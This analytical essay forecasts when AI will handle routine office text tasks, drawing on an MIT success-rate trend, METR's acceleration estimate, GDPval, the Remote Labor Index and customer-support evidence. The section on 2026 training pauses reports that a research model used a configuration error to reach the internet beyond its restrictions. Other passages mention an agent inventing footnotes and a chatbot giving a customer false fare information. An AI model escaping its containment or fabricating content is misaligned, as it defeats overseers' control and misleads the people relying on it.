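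The flat curve has an even stranger effect on the time horizons. By the study's coefficients, the best models' 60% horizon rose from about an hour and a half in spring 2024 to 67 hours in summer 2025. Their 80% horizon rose from about three seconds to less than three minutes over the same period, and Mertens and colleagues note that it never exceeded about five minutes. The curve is so flat that going from 60% to 80% success requires a task about 1,500 times shorter, compared with only eight times shorter if the slope were −1.08.

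AI's estimated success rate falls slowly beyond the 80% horizon of a few minutes. On the same curve, the models that just reached 80% on three-minute tasks would succeed at 77% of ten-minute tasks and 72% of one-hour tasks. The horizon is an extrapolation, because 99% of the examples took a person about six minutes or more. The study therefore has very little evidence about the quickest office tasks, such as forwarding a message to the right person.

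The same problem appears at stricter quality bars. At the superior level, task length doubled every 1.6 months, which Mertens and colleagues describe as even faster progress. Yet by their other measure, failures would take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at that level, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimally sufficient level. They warn that an almost flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with hardly any improvement, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates. Success rates are clearly the better measure for forecasting routine office work.

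### Gradual or abrupt progress?

Mertens and colleagues use the slope to distinguish two kinds of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and then does the same at longer ones. In a "rising tide", success rates climb more slowly on tasks of all lengths at once. They find a rising tide. MIT FutureTech's press release *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with METR's evidence of rapid surges.

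But the slope only determines whether success rates on short and long tasks rise together. The yearly rise in log-odds determines how quickly success on any one task changes. Going from 10% to 90% success requires the log-odds to rise by 4.4, which would take nearly 11 years at the study's rate of 0.411 a year. With a slope of −2, METR's doubling times of seven and four months correspond to yearly rises of about 1.0 and 1.8, so the same change would take a little over four years or about two and a half years, respectively. Success on METR's tasks has therefore risen more than twice as fast, despite their longer doubling time.

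A flat slope does not protect workers if progress speeds up. If the log-odds for office work started rising as fast as METR's, AI would improve at short and long tasks at almost the same time, and workers would have few harder text tasks to move to. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge part of this, warning that workers may struggle to escape automation by switching to other text-based work.

The study gives good evidence of steady progress over the six quarters its trend covers, but that is a very short period on which to base a claim about the next decade. Separate estimates for each quarter are close to the fitted trend. Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and most job families improved by similar amounts. Larger models, by contrast, had their greatest advantage on short tasks. The study's coefficients imply that models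 with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) succeeded at 73% of ten-minute tasks, compared with 63% for smaller models. On 24-hour tasks, the figures were 57% and 51%. An office that used a small model to save money would therefore see the largest drop in success on its shortest tasks.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. Thousands of tasks could each go from failure to success in one model release, at different times, and the average would still rise smoothly. The researchers could not follow a single task through many generations of models, because they collected at most two examples of each O*NET task, usually with five answers to each. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, similarly notes that the best models' success rate of about two-thirds could come from reliable success on some tasks or occasional success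 on all of them. The researchers can't tell which, because they have no repeated answers from one model to the same prompt.

The claim that a rising tide makes workers less likely to be caught off guard is probably true of a whole profession. The study offers little reassurance to a clerk who spends most of the week matching invoices to orders, because that job depends on one or two tasks.

### What the grades leave out

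One example task was to write a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel with a wedding, a broken lift and two housekeepers off sick. The paper presents one of the answers as good, and its arithmetic is sound, with shifts totalling 514 hours against a limit of 760. But the model invented the staff, so the roster is usable without edits only in the hotel the prompt describes. A manager of a real hotel would have to rebuild it around receptionists who have childcare, holidays and colleagues they refuse to work with.

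All the examples are self-contained in this way, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out work in which people open files, use other software or go back and forth with colleagues. The success rates are therefore best read as applying to work that someone has already prepared for the AI.

Some of the task lengths are also doubtful. In another example, the model only had to write a plan for a tutor's half-hour video call to help a student with dyslexia revise an essay, but the grader put the task at 30 minutes, the length of the call itself. The blog *Rising Tides* questioned this estimate, and also thought a week was far too long for the factory training programme. Except in a small pilot, graders gave their estimates after reading the AI's answers, which may have influenced them.

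Graders had to imagine a manager's verdict, but unlike a real manager, they faced no consequences if they were wrong. Almost every answer had only one grader, so there is no way to know how often two experienced workers would have agreed. *Rising Tides* suggests that graders may also have been tired or charitable when they judged the longer tasks, and that people on Prolific probably guessed that AI had written the text, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. Better procedure also made the curve flatter. The slope was −0.24 where the researchers randomised the order of the answers, compared with −0.36 where they did not.

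The blogger's criticism of the first step, the screening, is less convincing. GPT-4 screened the tasks under instructions to consider tools that might become available within the next year or two, and the blogger concludes that part of the dataset reflects predictions about AI. But the screening only decided which tasks to include, and people then graded answers that the models had written.

GPT-5's role is a more serious concern, because it wrote and checked the examples and was also one of the 41 models. It may have written prompts that suit models like itself, with every constraint listed. A real request is often vaguer, such as a forwarded e-mail with "can you sort this out?" at the top.

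Other features of the design probably made AI look worse than it is. Nobody adapted the instructions to each model or sent an answer back with comments, as an employee with a chatbot would. The models are also old now, and no independent group appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. If the study's trend continued for another year, the best models of August 2026 would succeed at about 79% of 90-minute tasks, but the published data don't include grades for those models.

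## What date does the trend give, and what could move it?

At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured in the MIT study, the best models will write usable answers to nine in ten 90-minute text tasks by about September 2028, and to 99 in 100 by July 2034. Both dates come from a single formula and are less certain than their precision suggests.

### From the formula to a date

The study's trend for the best models of each quarter is:

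log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀ T + 0.411 × R

T is again the task length in minutes, and R is the model's release date in years after 1 January 2023. For a 90-minute task, the first two terms add up to −0.164. A model from mid-May 2024 has an R of 1.375, which adds 0.565. Its log-odds of success are therefore 0.401, which is a success rate of 60%.

A forecaster gets a date by choosing a success rate and solving for R. A rate of 90% means log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197, so R is (2.197 + 0.164) / 0.411 = 5.74, which corresponds to late September 2028. The table gives dates for other lengths and rates, where success means an answer that a manager could use without edits.

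| Time a person needs | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Aug 2029 | Aug 2033 |
| 1.5 hours | Oct 2026 | Sep 2028 | Jul 2030 | Jul 2034 |
| 8 hours | Apr 2027 | Apr 2029 | Feb 2031 | Feb 2035 |

The date depends far more on the required success rate than on the task length. Raising the task length from five minutes to eight hours delays each date by a year and a half, while raising the success rate from 80% to 99% delays it by nearly eight years. The trend line for 90-minute tasks crossed 50% in May 2023, so anyone who takes "most" to mean just over half of attempts could say that AI reached this point years ago.

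The middle row is a fair guide to office work, since the best models of summer 2025 would have passed about as many office tasks as 90-minute tasks. The first date in that row has passed, but without grades for newer models, we can't check whether they reached 80%.

### What the study's ranges cover

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will succeed at 88–97% of tasks at minimally sufficient quality, 85–96% at average quality and 78–91% at superior quality. At the pace of progress for minimally sufficient answers, the step up to average quality takes about eight months, and the step up to superior quality takes two to three years. They also suggest that models could reach near-perfect success at average quality by 2035, though they don't define "near-perfect" and stress that this projection is much more uncertain.

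The 88–97% range is the spread between long and short tasks, not a margin of error. The formula predicts that models from the start of 2030 will have a success rate of 96% on six-minute tasks and 89% on 120-hour tasks, and nearly all the tasks in the data fall between those lengths. "By 2030" therefore seems to mean the beginning of that year.

The researchers calculated the 90% confidence band from the standard error of one number, the yearly gain of 0.411. That standard error is 0.020, so the band covers yearly gains from 0.378 to 0.444. If nothing else is uncertain, 90-minute tasks will reach 90% between June 2028 and February 2029.

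An eight-month window is implausibly narrow. It assumes that the pace never changes and that the curve has the right shape. It also accounts for little of the chance variation in which models were available. The trend is based on 31,596 grades of only 20 models, and a different 20 might have given a noticeably different trend. The standard error allows for similarities among grades from the same person, but not among grades for the same model.

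Adding more grades has hardly moved the dates. Mertens and colleagues' rounded March figures for three- to four-hour tasks, extended in the same way, reach 90% around October 2028, compared with January 2029 using the July coefficients. This suggests that noise in the grades isn't the main problem, but both versions rely on the same generation of models.

### The part of the curve nobody has seen

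By summer 2025, the trend had reached a success rate of only about 78%, even on six-minute tasks. Every success rate in the table of dates is higher, so all the dates depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data.

The study uses a logistic curve, on which the failure rate eventually falls by about a third every year. Mertens and colleagues found similar projections with a complementary log-log curve, which follows from assuming that fatal errors arrive at random during a task, much as in Ord's account of time horizons. The next table compares these two curves with a straight line and with a logistic curve on which 5% of tasks can never pass. All four go through 60% in May 2024 and 71% in August 2025.

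| Curve for 90-minute tasks | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Oct 2026 | Sep 2028 | Jul 2030 | Jul 2034 |
| Complementary log-log | Nov 2026 | Feb 2029 | Mar 2031 | Jan 2036 |
| Straight line | Jul 2026 | Aug 2027 | Mar 2028 | Aug 2028 |
| Logistic, 5% of tasks never pass | Nov 2026 | Jul 2029 | Never | Never |

The straight line must eventually be wrong, because it passes 100% in September 2028, but six quarters of data are too few to distinguish it from the other three curves. All four curves reach 80% within four months of each other, but the dates for the three that ever reach 99% are spread over more than seven years.

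The failure rate may stop falling before it reaches zero, because some requests are ambiguous and some graders will reject an answer that others would accept. This is a more realistic worry than the choice between the first two curves. If one task in twenty always fails for these reasons, models reach 90% success about nine months later than they otherwise would and never reach 95%. If one in ten does, they pass 80% only three months later but never reach 90%. Success rates in the data are too low to show whether failures will level off at 5% or 10%.

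Part of any floor would come from the graders. About 40% of the grades came from people who had failed one of the four attention checks. Across all 41 models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.336 a year among these graders, compared with 0.414 among those who had failed none. Using only the careful graders makes the 90% date for 90-minute tasks nearly eleven months earlier than using only the others. An employer would not have to wait those extra months, since they reflect careless grading.

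The 99% column may also describe a standard that no employer applies to its own employees, since nobody knows how often people would pass.

### Have the models of 2026 kept to the trend?

There is evidence from other tests that progress has sped up, but none directly from office tasks. METR examined Anthropic's research and development for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Its researchers saw training data and results for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

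The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

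The MIT trend covers almost the same period. If success on office tasks had sped up as much as the index, the MIT trend would be far too slow. If the yearly gain were 1.9 times as large from October 2025, success on 90-minute tasks would reach 90% in April 2027, 95% in April 2028 and 99% in May 2030.

This is probably too optimistic. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the improvement. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4 times the old pace, 90-minute tasks would reach 90% in November 2027 and 99% in January 2032. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

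Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The estimate also includes models that the public cannot use, and an office benefits from a better model only after its developer releases it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before.

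### AI research, office training and tools

METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Much of this help is still AI assisting human researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Faster individual work speeds up a whole company by less, because experiments still take time and have to share the same computers.

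If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the yearly gain could keep growing, and even the 1.9-fold dates would be too late. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

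Faster AI research may improve replies to complaints less than it improves computer programs, because replies are hard to score. Companies could pay experienced workers to grade replies and train models on the grades, much as the MIT researchers paid them to test models. This would probably raise success rates on office tasks faster than general progress alone, but human grading is slow and expensive, and a model trained this way may get higher grades without becoming more useful to customers.

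Tools would help with some of the remaining failures. The model that overcharged two groups for calamari might have got the bill right if it had used a spreadsheet or checked its sums. Better memory and access to office files would add much less to the success rates in the study, because its prompts are self-contained. They would mainly widen the range of work those rates apply to. Progress on self-contained tasks could therefore slow near 95% while AI became much more useful in offices.

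### Computation, money and smaller models

Mertens and colleagues give three reasons to expect slower progress. Developers have already increased training computation by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Algorithms may be showing signs of slower improvement. Physical limits may also slow improvements in hardware.

Training computation for leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, but the best chips have improved by only about 35% a year. Companies have made up the difference, roughly a factor of three a year, mostly by buying more chips and the electricity to run them. At this rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost nearly $80 billion in four years. The richest companies might pay this if AI earned enough, but they could not keep tripling their spending for long.

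These concerns are compatible with METR's finding, which covers only the next 12 months at one company. Progress could easily be faster than the MIT trend in 2027 and slower in the early 2030s. The 90% date would then come earlier, while the 99% date might stay the same or come later.

The cost of running models matters too, since an office may not pay for the best one. The study's coefficients imply that large models are ahead of small ones by about a year of progress on five-minute tasks and eight months on 90-minute tasks, after allowing for whether a model came out before or after the start of 2025. A firm that uses a small model to answer routine e-mails should therefore expect to be about a year behind the dates in the first row of the table. To stay only a year behind, it would have to keep replacing its model as small models improve.

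### How much did the training pauses of 2026 matter?

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (Yicai, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

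Anthropic has announced a longer delay. It postponed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

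Neither interruption moves the dates much. At the MIT study's pace, six weeks of progress raises an 81% success rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and 11 days raises it by 0.2. If every company had stopped for six weeks and never caught up, the date for reaching 90% success on 90-minute tasks would have moved from late September to early November 2028.

The effect on the best available model is probably smaller. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic's American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. When one company pauses, its customers can often switch to a competitor's model that is nearly as good.

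Other measures Anthropic announced with the delay could matter more if they last. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days.

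Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a 14-day wait would use up much of the time before the next model was ready, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could outlast it. Researchers could keep using the previous model, so progress would slow but not stop. Amodei wants Congress to pass safety rules because voluntary measures do not bind competitors. A law that forced every American company to wait, or let a regulator block a release, would slow improvement in the best available model, which one company's pause can hardly do.

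### Is the projection an upper bound?

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, meaning that progress is unlikely to be faster, because of limits on computation, algorithms and hardware. These reasons are more persuasive for later dates. Projecting the same pace to 2034 extends the trend for about seven times as long as the period over which it was measured. If the yearly gain halved from January 2027, the success rate on 90-minute tasks would reach 90% in June 2030, 95% in February 2034 and 99% in early 2042.

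The continued trend is hard to defend as an upper bound for the next two or three years. It would be one only if the pace couldn't increase, and METR's evidence suggests that it did increase soon after the last models in the MIT sample came out. The MIT study may also understate what a careful employer would get from the same models on the same prompts, because it used fixed instructions and single attempts.

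The date for 90% success on 90-minute tasks is April 2027 with the 1.9-fold acceleration and June 2030 if the pace of progress halves. That range is more than four times as wide as the study's confidence band, so the projection works better as a middle estimate. For 99% success, the range is 2030 to 2042, even before allowing for tasks on which no answer would satisfy the grader.

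## Do results on test tasks carry over to paid work?

The graders in the MIT study imagined how a manager would judge the answers, and no customer received them. Two other tests come closer to paid work because they compare AI's output with professionals' work. When these tests appeared in autumn 2025, AI nearly matched the professionals on one and failed almost every task on the other.

### Two tests against professionals

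*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of the same name, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes a professional seven hours on average.

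Experts from the same occupation then ranked unlabelled deliverables, some by AI and some by a professional. A single comparison took more than an hour. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

On these tasks, experts preferred the AI's version more than twice as often as the professional's. But a grader can prefer one of two reports and still be unwilling to send either to a client. Graders also agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably tell which deliverables came from AI, because Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name.

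The other test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, mostly collected by paying freelancers on the marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. One project asks for a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, and another asks for a new arrangement of a well-known song. Three people judge each AI deliverable, which passes if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept it and that it is at least as good as the freelancer's work.

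The best agent at launch, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
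| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept it and it matches the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8% in the last row. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the money runs out.

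Passing this test doesn't necessarily mean that using the AI saves money. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects ended before reaching the limit.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Project length is probably not the main reason AI does worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, even though the Index's projects take people four times as long. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it finishes some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

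The type of output explains more. Evaluators had to be able to judge each project in a web browser, mostly by looking or listening, so the collection leans heavily towards multimedia, where models are weaker than they are at text. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues list report writing and data retrieval among the few things agents did well when the benchmark launched.

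The early set-up also lowered the agents' scores. Brand and Burnham note that agents at first had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers fixed the worst of these problems, so the low scores mostly reflected the agents' limited ability.

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index contains much short, non-specialist text work. GDPval's reviewers chose tasks that seemed to need well over five minutes, and the people who wrote the tasks came from well-paid occupations. A few GDPval tasks come close, such as one in which a representative at a US government agency looks up rules online to answer an e-mail about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for federal employees. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve any dealings with the client, which rules out most of what a receptionist or complaints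 handler does.

A low score can also reflect which fields a test covers. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores just 12% on their test. But they chose fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, which produce a great deal of routine correspondence.

For office work, GDPval is the more informative of the two main tests, because its outputs are mostly documents. If experts usually prefer AI's version of a report that takes a professional seven hours, AI can probably write a good enough reply to a letter about a late parcel. It is more likely to struggle with the records, rules and people involved in answering the letter, which GDPval mostly leaves out.

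### Customer support as a test case

Customer support is probably the best place to look for cases where test results don't carry over to paid work. The messages are short, the work needs little specialist training, and firms have been trying to automate it for years.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer service. The agent represents a shop or an airline and talks to a simulated customer, who reveals what they want bit by bit. It has tools for looking up and changing orders, and a written policy to follow, which forbids changes to the cheapest air tickets, for example. A program then checks whether the firm's database ends up as it should, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if its replies are friendly.

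GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had carried the same independent 39% risk of failure, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight, so the failures must have clustered in certain tasks. This clustering helps a firm that can recognise those tasks and send them to a person.

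These results are old, and models have improved a lot since. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 96.7% of the telecoms tasks in a successor test, τ²-bench. Two months earlier, no model had scored above 49% on those tasks. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only one of the test's fields, but it is good evidence that agents can follow a clear policy through a conversation. Both versions of the test give the agent a complete policy and correct records, which not every real shop has.

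*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study, followed 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits, which suggests that AI can learn skills that people gain through practice if a firm has enough recorded conversations. But people still sent every reply, and the underlying model was much weaker than those of 2026, so the 15% gain is weak evidence of what AI could now do alone.

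Firms that tried to replace staff with AI have had mixed results. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted it still needed the roles.

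In both reversals, managers misjudged what a system could take over. The two cases are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a firm that replaces part of its support team without trouble rarely makes the news. Klarna also kept its assistant and had to decide only how much work to leave to it.

Vendors' advertised rates need similar care. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for anything more. Some of the customers who leave have given up. Suppose an agent handles 100 conversations and the vendor counts 65 as resolved. If 15 of those customers gave up, the true rate is 50%. Only a follow-up survey, or a check on how many customers came back through another channel, would reveal the difference.

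### What a complete prompt hides

In a real office, someone first has to find the information that a self-contained prompt already includes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out a task's context takes effort, and models performed worse when given less context. They also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a firm's own software or conversations between people. Replying to a tenant about a missed repair, for example, can easily involve all four.

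One other test, APEX-Agents from the recruitment company Mercor, makes models search through a folder full of files, including many that belong to other clients and unfinished projects. Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30% in February 2026, well below GDPval's 74%, even though the tasks take experts only about two hours. The tasks are also deliberately difficult and come from law, banking and consulting, so the unrelated files can't explain the whole gap.

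Another problem is that test writers tend to remove exceptions to written rules, because an unexplained exception makes the correct answer disputable. For example, a written policy may allow refunds within 30 days, but a good clerk knows that the firm promised one customer 60 days after botching an earlier order. Each exception is rare, but a large share of messages may involve at least one.

An AI's mistakes can do more harm when it can act in other software. A bad draft that would have wasted a few minutes of someone's time may embarrass the whole firm if an agent sends it out. The browser agent that made up footnotes for a writer at Epoch AI also let its cursor hover over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't sent, and the writer was able to step in.

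The firm is also responsible for the mistake. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 in damages, interest and fees. The sum is small, but if a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to every customer who asks, the firm could owe it thousands of times.

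### The price of checking a reply

Whether these weaknesses rule out automation depends on what they cost. Take an invented support desk where a person needs six minutes to answer a ticket. AI drafts every reply at almost no cost, a member of staff reviews each draft in 1.5 minutes, and redoing a bad one takes the full six minutes. If p is the share of drafts that are good enough, the staff time per ticket is:

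1.5 + (1 − p) × 6 minutes

At 60% success this comes to 3.9 minutes, and at 90% to 2.1 minutes. The desk saves time whenever p is above 25%, so even a mediocre model is worth using. But no model can get this below 1.5 minutes as long as someone reads every draft. Going from 90% to 99% success would save only about another half a minute.

The time saved in this calculation depends on a short review. A reviewer who has to open the customer's file to check a date may need four minutes, which would save very little time. Fixing a bad draft can also take more work than starting again. The Epoch AI writer gave Claude about forty comments on a draft article over two rounds, and concluded that rewriting it from scratch would be better. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the success rate of OpenAI's research agents on communication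 tasks at 69%, but adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Now suppose the desk stops reviewing and sends every draft. Staff time falls to nothing for good replies, but each bad one reaches a customer and causes some loss, L, which covers the extra correspondence, refunds and lost goodwill. Measured in minutes of staff time, sending drafts unread is cheaper than reviewing them if:

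L < 6 + 1.5 / (1 − p)

| AI success rate | Staff time per ticket with review | Skip the review if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 2.1 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 1.8 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 1.6 minutes | 2 hours 36 minutes |

A wrong answer about opening hours may take staff ten minutes to fix, mostly to write a second e-mail and apologize. At 90% success, the desk would save time by not reviewing such replies. If staff time costs $30 an hour, mistakenly promising a $200 refund costs as much as 400 minutes of work. Skipping review is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one reply in 260 is wrong, a success rate above roughly 99.6%.

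The most useful success rate therefore depends on the kind of letter. If staff review the letters, employers get most of the benefit by the time models reach 90%. The last few percentage points matter a great deal for letters sent without review, and on the MIT trend models need almost six years to get from 90% to 99% on five-minute tasks. An employer who can sort tickets by risk doesn't have to wait that long, because replies to low-risk tickets can go out unread while staff check the refunds.

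Real reviewers also miss some bad drafts. If they catch only four in five, and each one they miss adds 400 minutes of work, the average ticket takes about ten minutes at a 90% success rate, compared with six for a person who writes by hand and makes no mistakes. A clerk who made the same mistake in one letter out of 100 would also average about ten minutes a ticket, so a firm can't tell whether AI saves time without knowing its own staff's error rate, and few firms measure it.

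Having a second model do the review would remove much of the cost, but current evidence suggests this is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25%, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Letters should be easier to judge than 3D models, and OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. A second model can probably improve drafts and flag doubtful ones, but a firm that relies on it to certify them would be accepting its errors unchecked.

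Setting up the system also takes time, because someone has to connect it to the order records, write down the refund policy with its exceptions, and test the result. If this takes 200 hours and the desk saves 3.9 minutes per ticket (the saving at 90% success with review), the desk recovers the time after about 3,100 tickets. That takes just over three days at a firm with a thousand tickets a day, but about 15 months at a firm with ten a day, which may have changed its products or software by then. Cheaper models barely help the small firm, because nearly all of its cost is people's time.

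### How much of this work AI does now

Many people use AI, but few use it daily for work. In December 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published figures from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that 60% to 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% of individuals use it daily for work.

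That 10% is a share of people rather than of working hours, so someone who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts the same as someone who drafts every letter with it. The survey also covers adults in general, including many who have no desk job or no job at all, so daily use must be higher among office staff. Even so, the OECD found that daily use at work was low across occupations. It would be surprising if AI already did most routine text work, measured in hours, anywhere outside a few unusual firms.

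Most AI use still seems to start with a person. Economists at Ramp, which provides company payment cards, compared firms' AI use by day of the week with their card spending. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of AI use, measured in tokens, fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If agents were working around the clock on their own, Sunday's share of AI use should have risen.

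This evidence is suggestive, but it may miss the kind of automation that matters here. An agent that answers suppliers' emails would follow the office week even without supervision, because suppliers mostly write from Monday to Friday. Token counts also give most weight to whatever uses the most text, and a coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a letter-writing agent does in a month.

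Freelance markets give more direct evidence, because a client who drafts a product description with ChatGPT never posts the job. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's management has acknowledged that AI has hurt contracts worth $500 or less. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects and found 32% fewer writing jobs and 20% fewer translation jobs in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%.

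AI can't explain all of this decline. The whole market shrank by 19.1% in the same half-year, about ten percentage points less than entry-level work, and postings for IT and networking had fallen by 27% in 2025, nearly as much as writing. Some clients may have left for other platforms or cut their budgets. But one would expect AI to affect small, cheap writing jobs first, because the client can judge the result in a minute, loses little if it is bad, and doesn't have to connect the AI to other systems. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours, which is consistent with the market losing its simplest jobs.

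OpenAI's data on its business customers suggest that better test results lead to more use. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that these customers were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier, and that growth was faster in the kinds of work where GDPval scores had improved more. These are a vendor's own data, and they show only an association. Technical staff also use the strongest models more often than other staff do, but this may be because their problems are harder, not because they are more enthusiastic. A cheap model is usually enough for simple tasks such as rewording a payment reminder.

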